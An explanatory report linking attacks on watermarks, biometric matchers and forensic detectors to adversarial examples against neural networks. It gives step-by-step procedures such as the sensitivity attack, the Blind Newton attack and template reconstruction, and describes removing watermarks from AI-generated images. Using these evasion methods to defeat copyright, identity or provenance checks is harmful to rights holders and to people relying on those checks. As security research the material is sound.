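# Attacks on watermarking, biometrics and multimedia forensics before deep learning, and what they anticipated about adversarial examples

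## What the detectors compute and what an adversarial example is

Digital watermarking, biometric recognition and multimedia forensics are branches of signal processing that all use detectors. A detector is a program that takes in a signal, such as a photograph or a fingerprint scan, and returns yes or no, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. From the late 1990s onward, researchers showed that an attacker could often reverse the result by making a small, calculated change to the signal. In 2013 two groups reported a similar weakness in classifiers built by machine learning, including the deep neural networks (layered functions with millions of adjustable weights) that were then setting records in image recognition. Inputs that exploit this weakness are now called adversarial examples.

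A digital watermark is a faint pattern that the owner of an image, song or film adds to it so that a machine can recognise the file later. Owners use watermarks to prove copyright and identify illegal copies. The pattern has to be invisible. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, add that nobody should be able to separate it from the work and that it should survive ordinary processing such as compression and noise removal. The simplest detector computes a correlation. It multiplies each pixel by the matching entry of the secret pattern, adds up the products and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

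A biometric matcher compares a face, finger or iris with a record from an earlier visit. The record is often a template, which *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates* (Adler, 2003) describes as a compact digital representation calculated from the sample image. The matcher computes a match score from the new image and the template, and accepts the person if the score is high enough. Today's face recognition systems use a neural network to turn each image into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) measure the similarity of two faces by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A cosine is a correlation divided by the lengths of the vectors, so a modern matcher computes much the same sum as a watermark detector, but only after applying a long and complicated function to the image.

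Forensic tools measure statistical traces that a camera or an editing program leaves by accident. Barni, Stamm and Tondi, in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics* (2018), survey tools that detect resizing, smoothing, contrast adjustment, or a second round of JPEG compression. One method detects the second compression by counting the leading digits of the numbers inside a JPEG file, because compressing a picture twice disturbs their usual frequencies. Other tools link a photograph to a camera through the fixed noise pattern of the camera's sensor, called the sensor fingerprint or PRNU. Barni and colleagues stress that these traces are weak and note that most designers of forensic tools did not allow for an adversary.

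### One correlation detector in numbers

Take a greyscale image x of 512 × 512 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. That makes 262,144 pixels. The owner draws a random pattern W of the same size, half of its entries +1 and half −1, and adds it to the image, so that every pixel becomes one step brighter or one step darker. The detector then computes

(x + W)·W = x·W + W·W

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The term W·W is always 262,144, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. The term x·W is the image's accidental resemblance to the pattern. Average brightness drops out of it, because the +1s and −1s cancel, and what remains behaves like a sum of random contributions. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 50, the sum has a standard deviation of 50 × √262,144 = 50 × 512 = 25,600. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are far from independent,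 but the figure holds up anyway, because the random signs in W do the scrambling.

Unmarked images score around 0 and marked ones around 262,144, so a threshold halfway between them, at 131,072, is 5.12 standard deviations from the average of each group. In a normal distribution, the probability of a score beyond that point is about 0.00000015. The detector therefore finds a watermark in roughly one out of 6.5 million unmarked images, and misses a real one about as rarely.

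The corresponding figure in biometrics is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts. *False Match Rate (FMR)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it only for "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face or finger and don't try to pass for anyone else. The watermark figure of one in 6.5 million likewise covers only images that turn up by chance. Anyone who knows W can add it to a picture of their choice, and the detector will then almost always report a watermark.

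Distortion is the general word for how much a signal has changed. For images, engineers usually start from the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared difference between the two versions, and convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means less change, and halving every pixel's change adds 6 decibels. The watermark W moves each pixel by 1, so the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 48.1 dB. PSNR is only a rough guide to visibility, because an error in a smooth sky lowers the PSNR as much as the same error in foliage, where few people would notice it.

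The decision boundary, where the detector's answer changes, is the set of images whose correlation with W is exactly 131,072. It is a flat surface in a space of 262,144 dimensions, perpendicular to W. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) states the general rule that a linear score changes fastest in the direction of its weight vector, which here is W. The smallest change that removes the watermark is therefore to subtract a little over half of W. The score falls from about 262,144 to just under 131,072 while each pixel moves by half a grey level, for a PSNR of 54.2 dB. Random changes of that size would barely move the score. Image files store whole numbers, so a practical attacker would instead undo the mark in slightly more than half of the pixels, for a PSNR of about 51.1 dB. Either way, the removal distorts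 the image less than the embedding did, and it brings the image closer to the unmarked original.

### What the attacker can see

All of this assumed that the attacker knew W. An attack with full knowledge of the detector is called a white-box attack, and against a linear detector it takes one subtraction.

In a score-based attack, the attacker can submit signals and read the scores but cannot see inside the detector. Against this detector, that is nearly as good as seeing inside. Raising a single pixel by one grey level raises the score by 1 if W has a +1 there and lowers it by 1 if W has a −1. One reading of the untouched image and 262,144 such tests therefore reveal the whole pattern. Rounding the scores coarsely would prevent this particular attack. According to Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, the BioAPI consortium, an industry group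 for biometric software standards, advised vendors in 2001 to output match scores only in coarse steps. As the title indicates, Adler thought images could still be regenerated from such scores.

An attacker who sees only the detector's yes or no has to mount a decision-based attack. Changing one pixel of the marked image reveals nothing, because the score is about 131,000 above the threshold and the answer stays yes. The attacker has to find the decision boundary before learning anything about its direction.

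Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks on neural networks in this way, and NIST (2025) keeps the terms "score-based" and "decision-based" in its current taxonomy. The older term "oracle attack" is used differently in the two fields. In machine learning, Brendel and colleagues note, it often meant a score-based attack, and they avoided the word "oracle" because it does not convey what information the attacker has. In watermarking, it means querying a detector at will, generally for yes-or-no answers only, and this report uses that sense from here on. According to Quiring and colleagues, machine learning researchers had concentrated on white-box attacks up to 2017, whereas watermarking researchers had extensively studied attackers who see only a detector's output.

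The attacker's access to the system still matters a good deal in practice. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) treats systems that return a similarity score as vulnerable to known attacks, and studies systems that reveal only whether a login succeeded. Its attack recovered templates and face images from these systems too, provided the attacker could submit enough templates of their own.

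Some attackers fall between these levels. They may know what kind of detector they face but not its secret pattern or trained weights. They can build a surrogate detector and attack that instead of the real one. Biggio and colleagues assume the attacker can collect data similar to the original training set, label them with the target detector's outputs where those are available, and train the surrogate on them.

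### The common problem

Quiring and colleagues write the attacker's task in machine learning as an optimisation:

minimise d(t) subject to f_w(x + t) = y∗

Here x is the signal the attacker starts from, t is the change, d(t) is its size, f_w is the detector or classifier, and y∗ is the answer the attacker wants. The w stands for whatever determines the function's behaviour. They arrive at the same expression for watermark removal, with the marked signal as the starting point and "no detection" as the wanted answer. Impersonation and hiding an edit also fit the notation.

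| Attack | Starting signal x | What w stands for | Wanted answer y∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a watermark | The marked image | The secret pattern | No watermark |
| Impersonation | The impostor's own image, or any other | The matcher and the victim's template | Accept |
| Hiding an edit | The edited photograph | The forensic tool's statistics and thresholds | Not edited |
| Adversarial example | An input the model classifies correctly | The trained weights | A wrong class |

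Attacks on forensic detectors closely fit the definition of an adversarial example. Barni and colleagues describe an attacker with full knowledge as looking for the image closest to their own that the analysis gets wrong. In practice, many forensic tools work on features, which are summary statistics computed from the pixels. An attacker may find the ideal change to the features but have no way to turn it back into an image, or little control over how much it degrades the image.

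The definition of an adversarial example fits impersonation less closely. An attacker who feeds images straight into a face matcher, with no human watching, may not care whether the result resembles the starting image, or even a face. The condition f_w(x + t) = y∗ must still hold, but the size of t hardly matters unless a guard or passport clerk also inspects the picture.

An adversarial example here means an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed almost the same problem as the one above, which was to find the smallest r, in Euclidean length, for which the network assigns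 x + r to a chosen class and every pixel stays within its permitted range. A deep network is not linear, so no single subtraction solves this. They replaced the condition on the class with a penalty, minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error on the chosen class, and searched over the weight. For AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, they showed altered images of various things, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. That is about 1.7 grey levels out of 255, or a PSNR of 43.7 dB, which is somewhat more distortion than the watermark causes in the worked example but still hard to see.

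What counts as a wrong answer differs slightly between the two fields in the table. The ostrich label is wrong because anyone can see that the picture shows something else. A watermark is invisible, so the detector's "no" is wrong only because the file was once watermarked, and if the attacker subtracts all of W, "no" is arguably correct. A correlation detector is also not trained on data; its owner chose the pattern and the threshold. Quiring and colleagues accept that the boundaries in the two fields need not look alike; their claim is about the strategies for attacking them.

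In a second form of the problem, Biggio and colleagues fix a maximum distance and look for the change within it that lowers the score as far as possible. They do this because a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Suppose an attacker on the correlation detector subtracts three quarters of W instead of half, which still leaves a PSNR of 50.6 dB. The score drops to about 65,536. To catch even half of such images, the owner would have to lower the threshold to that level, only 2.56 standard deviations above the average for unmarked images, and the detector would then raise a false alarm on about one unmarked image in 190. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that the smallest changes are good for measuring how sensitive a model is, but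 that a test of its security should let the attacker use the full distance allowed.

### From 1997 to 2013

In 1997 Cox and Linnartz published a paper on public watermarks and their resistance to tampering. Quiring and colleagues cite it for removing a watermark by following the slope of the detector's score. The next year Linnartz and van Dijk analysed the sensitivity attack, which measures how small changes near the decision boundary alter a detector's yes-or-no output. In 1999 Soutar and colleagues described a hill-climbing attack on biometric systems, in which the attacker keeps each change to an image that raises the match score. In 2002 Matsumoto and colleagues showed that fake fingers made of plastic-like materials could fool fingerprint systems, and Adler published work on restoring face images from templates a year later.

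Early attacks on machine learning targeted spam filters. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, got messages past linear filters by changing a few words. Biggio and Roli describe the idea as changing the words with the largest weights first, so that the message stays readable. This follows the same logic as subtracting W, with a limit on the number of changes. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning was suitable for settings with an adversary. The same year, Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González published the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack on watermarks, which needs only yes-or-no answers from the detector and no prior knowledge of how the detector decides.

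The two 2013 papers started from different problems. Biggio and colleagues worked on security tasks, mainly detecting malicious PDF files, and wanted to know whether nonlinear classifiers were as easy to evade as linear ones. They used gradient descent to evade support vector machines, a standard type of classifier at the time, and small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, who are a party to the later dispute over who came first, the Szegedy group looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another and expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes they found were almost invisible.

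## Surviving noise and surviving an attacker

Random noise as faint as those almost invisible changes usually doesn't change a network's answer. Watermark designers knew the same contrast from their own detectors, and they distinguish robustness, the ability to withstand ordinary processing such as compression, resizing or noise, from security, the ability to withstand someone who attacks the detector. Machine learning researchers often call security "adversarial robustness", which confuses readers of both literatures. Here "robustness" on its own refers to ordinary processing.

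In June 1997 the record industry's international federation asked for proposals for an audio watermark. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) report in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* that the mark had to survive two conversions to analogue sound and back, stretching by 10%, MPEG compression, added noise and various filters. The federation also wanted there to be no other way to remove the mark without ruining the recording. An engineer can test a mark against each distortion on the list, but this second requirement covers everything else, including distortions nobody has invented yet.

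### Noise cancels, a pattern adds up

In the worked example, marked images score about 262,144 against the secret pattern W, and the threshold is 131,072. Suppose random noise raises or lowers each pixel of a marked image by one grey level, independently and with equal probability. The score changes by the sum of 262,144 products, each +1 or −1 at random. Most of these cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of only √262,144 = 512, or about 0.4% of the distance to the threshold.

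Subtracting W also changes every pixel by one grey level, so the PSNR is still 48.1 dB. But now every product has the same sign, so the score falls by 262,144. For N pixels, the aligned change moves the score √N times as far as random noise typically does, and here √N is 512. Removing the watermark with random noise in even one image out of six would take noise of about 256 grey levels per pixel, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Cox and Linnartz pointed out in 1998 that random noise of the same amplitude as the watermark fails to remove it.

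The owner relies on the same arithmetic. W can be faint and still detectable only because its 262,144 tiny contributions all shift the score in the same direction. This makes a correlation watermark robust to noise, but also fragile against anyone who knows the pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same account of adversarial examples. Suppose a linear model has n weights of average size m, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker can shift the score most, by εmn, by changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same, so an attack is always possible on a large enough image. They called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files. In one test, a linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing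 each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the worst direction for the model, raised the error rate to 99%.

They also tried training on noise as a defence. An ordinary neural network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, lowering the figure only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

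In 2016, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that if a nonlinear classifier's decision boundary curves only slightly near an input, the random noise needed to cross it is about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change, where d is the number of values in the input. For an image of 262,144 pixels, that factor is again 512.

The same arithmetic applies in both fields, but under different assumptions. A correlation detector is linear everywhere, while a deep network is at best roughly linear near a given image, so the √d rule depends on how well that approximation holds. Researchers have also proposed explanations of adversarial examples that do not start from linearity. The factor of √N is exact for W only because all its entries have the same size. The attacker's advantage over noise is smaller if a model puts most of its weight on a few inputs and the attacker's limit applies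 to each input separately.

Correlation detectors and deep networks also have different prospects for repair. A correlation detector is vulnerable to anyone who has its pattern, whichever pattern is chosen. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network can represent a function that stays constant around each training example, although nothing guarantees that training will find it. The watermark owner, however, has the advantage of a secret. W is random and contains no information about photographs, while a network's weights reflect data that an attacker may also be able to collect.

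### Distortions that need no key

Petitcolas and colleagues got past the √N barrier without knowing W. Their program StirMark stretches, shears, shifts, bends and rotates an image by unnoticeable random amounts, roughly as if it had been printed and rescanned. They tested it on an image carrying a well-known watermark from the company NEC. The watermark's detector measures the similarity between the original mark and the one it extracts, and StirMark reduced that similarity from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the threshold.

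In the worked example, shifting the marked image one pixel to the left lines up each entry of the hidden pattern with its neighbour's entry in the detector's copy of W. Since the entries are independent, the products cancel just as they do for noise, and the score drops from about 262,144 to about 0. Nobody would see the difference, but the PSNR is only about 24 dB if neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 48.1 dB for subtracting the whole of W. Measured pixel by pixel, this is a large change, so the √N comparison, which holds the size of the change fixed, does not rule out such a drop in the score.

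A detector can try to undo the shift by testing every possible position. Each image then has 262,144 chances to cause a false alarm, and at the old threshold about one unmarked image in 25 would do so. Raising the threshold to about 182,000 restores the original false alarm rate, but the detector then misses roughly one marked image in a thousand. That is acceptable for a plain shift. But StirMark bends the picture, so different regions move by different amounts, and the number of combinations to test soon becomes unmanageable.

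Commercial products did badly. Petitcolas and Anderson (1998), in *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems*, tested six of them. Two, Digimarc and SureSign, scored 16 out of 20 against version 1.0 of StirMark. Against version 2.2 all six scored zero. The following year Petitcolas and Anderson (1999), in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, published a benchmark of three systems, with these percentages of marks surviving:

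| Processing | Digimarc | University of Geneva | SureSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JPEG compression | 65 | 52 | 87 |
| Rotation with cropping | 95 | 74 | 37 |
| Random geometric distortion | 17 | 0 | 0 |

It isn't obvious whether this is a failure of robustness or of security. Petitcolas and colleagues chose their distortions to defeat detectors, which sounds like an attack on security, but printing and scanning a picture does something similar by accident. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, argue that intention can't distinguish the two, since people also compress images on purpose to remove a watermark. They count geometric distortion under robustness, along with compression and noise. For security they adopt Ton Kalker's definition, under which unauthorised people must be unable to remove, read or write the hidden message,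 but they exclude removal by ordinary processing. Security then mainly concerns how an attacker might learn the key.

That makes the theory cleaner, but an owner whose watermark is gone may not care which heading the loss falls under. The mosaic attack, also from the 1998 work, fits neither heading very well. It leaves the picture's pixels unchanged and alters only what reaches the detector. The attacker cuts a marked picture into small tiles, which a web page displays side by side. Visitors see the same picture as before, but a program that searches the web for watermarks finds only tiles too small to hold one.

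### Keeping the algorithm secret

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that nobody can realistically keep an encryption method secret for years. Cryptographers therefore assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key, and most watermarking researchers adopted Kerckhoffs's principle too. Cayre and colleagues object to relying on a secret method because nobody can measure how much protection the secrecy gives, but they explain that the principle doesn't oblige designers to publish their methods.

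In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, tested how well secrecy protects a watermark by inviting the public to break four audio watermarks in about three weeks. It published no description of any of them. For each one, contestants received a song without the watermark, the same song with it, and a second marked song from which they had to remove the mark without audible damage. An online oracle reported whether they had succeeded.

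*Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, recounts how a team from Princeton, Rice and elsewhere defeated all four. By comparing the two versions of the first song, the team worked out that one scheme hid its mark in very short echoes. They then searched patents and found what appeared to be the same scheme, along with the probable name of the company behind it. They also reconstructed a pattern of echo delays from the recording and took this pattern to be the secret key. It seemed to repeat every 16 frames, each a fiftieth of a second long. Two other schemes left recognisable traces at particular frequencies. The team defeated the fourth by making the timing waver by at most 0.6 milliseconds, which is the audio equivalent of bending a picture.

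The oracle accepted attacks on all four marks, and both attacks on one of the schemes also passed SDMI's listening test. Some argued afterwards that the attacks had degraded the music too much, but the team believed that with more material they could have reduced the damage to the level the watermarks themselves caused.

The SDMI attacks are of two kinds. The echo analysis uncovered a secret algorithm and what looked like its key, while the wavering required knowledge of neither. Freedom to Tinker's *How Watermarks Fail*, a blog post by a member of the team, compares the pair of marked and unmarked songs to the Rosetta Stone, because it shows where the watermark is, which helps remove it from other files. The post concludes that watermarks work best when each file exists in a single version and the public has no access to a detector. Copy protection can't meet those conditions, since it needs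 either a detector in every player or a different mark for every customer.

The BOWS contest ("Break Our Watermarking System") tried to measure how much keeping a watermarking algorithm secret protects the watermark. From December 2005 contestants attacked three watermarked photographs without knowing the algorithm. After three months the organisers published it and kept the contest open for another three. Attacked images had to stay above a PSNR of 30 dB, which would have ruled out even a one-pixel shift of most photographs. Barni and Piva give the results in ECRYPT's *Proceedings of the 2nd WAVILA Challenge (2nd WaCha)* (2007). The best average PSNR was about 39 dB while the algorithm was secret and 58.07 dB after publication. Andreas Westfeld achieved the higher figure mainly through a sensitivity attack with a very large number of queries, and made only limited use of the published details.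 Without his result, the best after publication was 36.76 dB, worse than the best while the algorithm was secret.

The two halves aren't a clean comparison, because fewer people took part in the second and they sent in ten times as many images. Barni and Piva still thought that knowing the algorithm must help somewhat. But a group at the University of Vigo matched Westfeld's result without that knowledge, so keeping the algorithm secret can't have given much protection against an attacker with enough queries.

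### How quickly the key leaks

If the algorithm is public, everything depends on the key, and every marked file gives away a little about it. Cayre and colleagues measure the leak with Claude Shannon's information theory. Let H(K) be the attacker's uncertainty about the key K before seeing anything. After a set of observations O, the remaining uncertainty is

H(K | O) = H(K) − I(K; O)

where I(K; O) is the information that the observations carry about the key. The security level is the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key accurately enough. For keys made of continuous numbers the remaining uncertainty loses its plain meaning, and they use Fisher information instead, which limits how accurate any unbiased estimate can be.

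In the worked example, W leaks if the owner adds the same W to every photograph. An attacker collects marked photographs, subtracts each one's average brightness and then averages them all. The unrelated pictures gradually cancel while W stays. After 100 photographs, what is left of the pictures still varies by about 5 grey levels per pixel, compared with W's single grey level, but the sign of the average already matches W at 58% of the pixels instead of 50%. The attacker can use these signs as a guess at W. Subtracting the guess from a new image, at one grey level per pixel, lowers the score by about 41,600, while random noise of the same strength moves it by about 512. Subtracting the guess at a little over three grey levels removes the watermark, with a PSNR of 38 dB. With 2,500 photographs the guess is right at 84% of the pixels, and one grey level is enough to remove the watermark.

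So the difference between an attacker who has the key and one who doesn't is a matter of degree, because each observation gives the attacker part of the factor of √N. An attacker who has both an original and its marked version doesn't need to average, because subtracting one from the other gives W exactly. Cayre and colleagues therefore calculate a separate security level for each type of observation: marked works alone, marked works with their hidden messages, and marked works with their originals. In their simulations for a longer journal version, *Watermarking security*, algorithms for separating mixed signals helped to recover the secret patterns of the common "spread spectrum" watermarks, which add pseudo-random patterns much like W.

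Their results for another method show that a mark can be secure in this sense without being robust. The method overwrites bits at secret positions with the bits of the message. If the messages are random, someone who sees only marked works learns nothing about the positions, however many works they collect, so the security level is infinite. With 512 possible positions and 64 message bits, though, about 9 works with known messages reveal the key. About 6 works with their originals reveal which positions carry the message but not their order, so the attacker can erase the message but not read it. If the overwritten bits are the lowest bits of the pixels, the attacker can destroy the mark without knowing the positions, because, as Petitcolas and colleagues observe, simple filtering removes such marks.

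### Watermarks in AI-generated images

Developers of image generators now watermark synthetic pictures so that a machine can recognise them later, and the leakage approach has carried over to these watermarks. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) deals with marks hidden in the random seed from which a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts a picture. It rates a scheme by how many marked images an attacker needs to estimate the key better than by guessing, relative to the length of the watermark signal.

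This covers only part of the danger. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) describes two ways to forge a watermark. A forger can obtain the secret key, or can use an adversarial example, altering an image so that the decoder extracts the same vector of numbers from it as from a genuinely marked one. The paper criticizes researchers for usually treating the two as one problem. Its own definition of security covers only the key and leaves the decoder's weakness to the field of adversarial machine learning. A scheme that leaks nothing about its key could therefore still accept forgeries.

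Petitcolas and colleagues left open whether any watermark could resist every distortion an attacker might choose. *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), shows that none can in the output of generative models if the attacker has two abilities. The attacker must be able to judge whether an output is still a good response to the prompt, and to make random changes that preserve quality often enough and, when repeated, lead within a reasonable time to practically any other good response. The attacker keeps only the changes that preserve quality, and after enough of them the result is close to a random good response. A usable detector must rarely raise false alarms, so it will almost certainly find no watermark in such a response. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

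The argument depends mostly on its premise about random changes. Good responses might form clusters that small changes cannot connect, or the attack might need too many steps to be practical. The argument also allows the picture to turn into a different one. That is fine for an attacker who wants any convincing image of a street protest, but useless to a pirate who wants a particular film. If the attacker has to stay within a grey level or two of the marked picture, the √N barrier again limits random changes and the watermark survives.

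In practice, attackers haven't needed to change the picture so much. In *Erasing the Invisible*, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, teams tried to remove invisible watermarks while preserving image quality. One track kept the watermarking methods secret and the other disclosed them, much as the two halves of BOWS had. The winning team, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. In 2025 Kassis and Hengartner presented UnMarker, an attack that needs neither queries to the detector nor knowledge of the scheme. It also worked on watermarks that were designed to be harder to remove because they alter the structure of the picture and not just its fine detail. The best of these was detected in only 43% of the attacked images.

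## Removing a watermark with a detector's yes-or-no answers

UnMarker works without a detector. An attacker who can query one can usually remove a watermark with much less damage to the picture, even if the detector answers only yes or no.

In the late 1990s, a plan to protect DVDs from copying would have put such a detector in every player and recorder. Film studios would watermark their films, and the detectors would check for the mark and block illegal copies. A manufacturer could seal the detector in a chip so that nobody could read the secret pattern from it. But anyone with a player could feed it altered copies of a film and see which ones it blocked. Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, asked whether someone could deduce the pattern this way, and how much work it would take.

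### Finding the pattern one pixel at a time

Cox and Linnartz had an answer for correlation detectors. Their sensitivity attack, from papers of 1997 and 1998, has five steps:

1. Turn a marked image into one on the decision boundary. For example, paint more and more of the picture grey until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The result doesn't have to look like anything.
2. Change one pixel of this image slightly and see whether the answer flips. This reveals whether the watermark made that pixel brighter or darker.
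3. Restore the pixel and do the same for every other pixel.
4. Combine the results into an estimate of the secret pattern.
5. Go back to the original marked image and subtract the estimate, at the lowest strength that turns the answer to no.

Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightnesses 120, 90, 80 and 50, and the secret pattern is (+1, −1, −1, +1). Adding the pattern gives the marked image (121, 89, 79, 51). Its score is 121 − 89 − 79 + 51 = 4, while the unmarked image scores 0. The detector answers yes to any score of 2 or more.

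The attacker darkens the first pixel one level at a time. The answer is still yes at 120 and 119, and changes to no at 118. So (119, 89, 79, 51) lies on the boundary, and the first entry of the pattern is +1, because darkening that pixel lowered the score. The attacker returns to the boundary image and darkens each of the other pixels by one level in turn. The answer stays yes for the second and third pixels, so their entries are −1. It changes to no for the fourth, so its entry is +1. The attacker has learned the whole pattern in six queries, and undoing the mark in any three of the pixels lowers the score to 1 and removes the mark.

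With four pixels there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, so trying them all would not take much longer than the attack. But each further pixel doubles the number of patterns and adds only one query to the attack. For the 262,144 pixels of the worked example, the number of possible patterns has 78,914 digits, while the attack takes about 25 queries to reach the boundary and then 262,144 tests. The attack needs so few queries because the detector adds up the pixels' contributions. At the boundary, a single pixel can change the detector's answer whatever the rest of the pattern is, so the attacker can work out each entry separately.

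Reading W from exact scores also took 262,144 tests, so a detector that returns only yes or no adds only about two dozen queries to the attack. At one query per second, the attack takes three days, and the attacker can then remove the watermark from every film that carries the same W.

W contains 262,144 unknown signs, one per pixel, and each answer from the detector gives at most one bit of information, so no attack can be sure of recovering all of W with fewer queries than pixels. El Choubassi and Moulin (2005), in *New sensitivity analysis attack*, came close to that minimum with a method that takes at most n + 1 operations for a signal of n values. The method estimates the watermark directly from the geometry of the detector's boundary. They also considered detectors more complicated than plain correlation.

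They also proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges on the watermark. The proof uses the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many random trials settles near its expected value. A simple averaging attack of this kind adds random patterns of +1s and −1s to an image on the boundary. The attacker reverses the sign of each pattern that produced a no, then averages all the patterns. Patterns that happen to resemble W raise the score, so the average slowly comes to resemble W. In the worked example, the attack needs about 412,000 queries to match the accuracy of averaging 2,500 marked photographs.

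Some designers hoped to stop sensitivity attacks by making the detector's answers partly random, but El Choubassi and Moulin (2007) got past this defense too in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors*. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, they used Fisher information to work out how accurately any such attack can estimate a watermark. Cayre and colleagues had used the same measure for leakage from marked files.

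### The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack

Until 2006 sensitivity attacks were a threat mainly to spread-spectrum watermarks. Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2006), in *The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, introduced a version that works against most other kinds of watermark as well and can also create forgeries. Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, write its objective as

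minimise d_y(t) subject to g(y + t) ≤ η

where y is the marked image, t the change, d_y(t) the resulting distortion, g the detection function and η the threshold. If the attacker measures quality by PSNR, d_y(t) is ‖t‖², the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. This is the common problem of attacks on detectors again, except that the attacker knows neither g nor η.

The attack gets around this by measuring distances. The attacker picks any pattern of changes s and scales it up until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Bisection, which keeps halving the interval between a strength that is too low and one that is high enough, finds the required scale α from the yes-or-no answers. The distortion needed to remove the watermark in the direction of s is then ‖αs‖², which the attacker can minimise with standard methods, almost as if the detector reported a score.

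Comesaña and Pérez-González implemented the attack as follows:

1. Generate faint random noise t. Keep doubling it until adding or subtracting it removes the watermark, then bisect to find the boundary. Call the squared length of the scaled noise γ.
2. Raise the first entry of t by 0.001, find the boundary again, and call the new squared length γ₁. The first component of the gradient is (γ₁ − γ)/0.001. Do the same for every other entry.
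3. Step against the gradient, to t − ξ∇, starting with ξ = 10, and find the boundary again. If the squared length has not fallen, multiply ξ by 0.7 and try again.
4. Stop if the image is good enough. Otherwise go back to the boundary search and repeat, using the new t.

Step 3 is a simple form of Armijo's rule, a standard way to choose a step size. Newton's method also uses second derivatives, but for an image of this size they would fill a matrix of about 69 billion entries, so Comesaña and Pérez-González left them out and used ordinary gradient descent.

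If the boundary is flat, one iteration can be enough. If D is the shortest distance to the boundary and θ is the angle between the direction s and the shortest path, the distance to the boundary along s is D/cos θ. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path, with a cosine of around 1/512 in the worked example, so the attack starts with a boundary point about 512 times farther away than the nearest one. But the gradient of (D/cos θ)² is a combination of only two directions, s and the shortest path, so a single step of the right length cancels s and leaves the shortest path.

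Estimating the gradient uses nearly all the queries. Assuming each return to the boundary takes 20 calls to the detector, computing all 262,144 components takes over five million calls. The attacker can instead compute only some of the components and set the rest to zero, which still gives a direction that reduces the distortion, though less efficiently.

### What happened in the BOWS contest

The BOWS contest of 2005 and 2006 publicly tested these attacks on an unfamiliar watermark. Its online detector answered yes or no and reported the PSNR. Westfeld (2006) reports in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* that each internet address could make 40 requests a day at first, 5,000 a day from January and 3,000 from the end of March. Even at 5,000 a day, one full gradient of the Blind Newton attack would have taken almost three years.

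Comesaña and Pérez-González avoided the limit by finding the key. They did not compete, because one of them sat on the contest's steering committee. After the organisers named the algorithm in the second stage, they took its inventors' published code and tried one key after another on all three images. After nine days, they found that key 7168 produced the same message, "BOWS*", from each image. They could then run the detector on their own computers as often as they liked.

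They then ran the blind attack without using anything they had learned about the watermark. A single iteration gave PSNRs of 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 dB. In Westfeld's tests, random noise removed the same watermarks only at 17 to 20 dB, so the blind attack changed the pixels about 80 times less. It also did better than a simple attack that used the key, which reached 53.5 to 56.9 dB. But they could query the detector without limit only because they knew the key, so the result applies to an attacker with unlimited access, which no contestant had.

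The attack exceeded 40 dB on all three images with only 4,096 of the 262,144 gradient components. At 20 queries per component, that takes about 82,000 queries per image, or seven weeks for all three at 5,000 queries a day. A contestant could just about have managed this, and it would have won the first stage. The worked example gives a similar result. An attacker who knows W at only 4,096 pixels must change each of them by 32 grey levels, which gives a PSNR of 36.1 dB, 18 dB lower than with all of W. The loss on the BOWS images was at most 16 to 18 dB.

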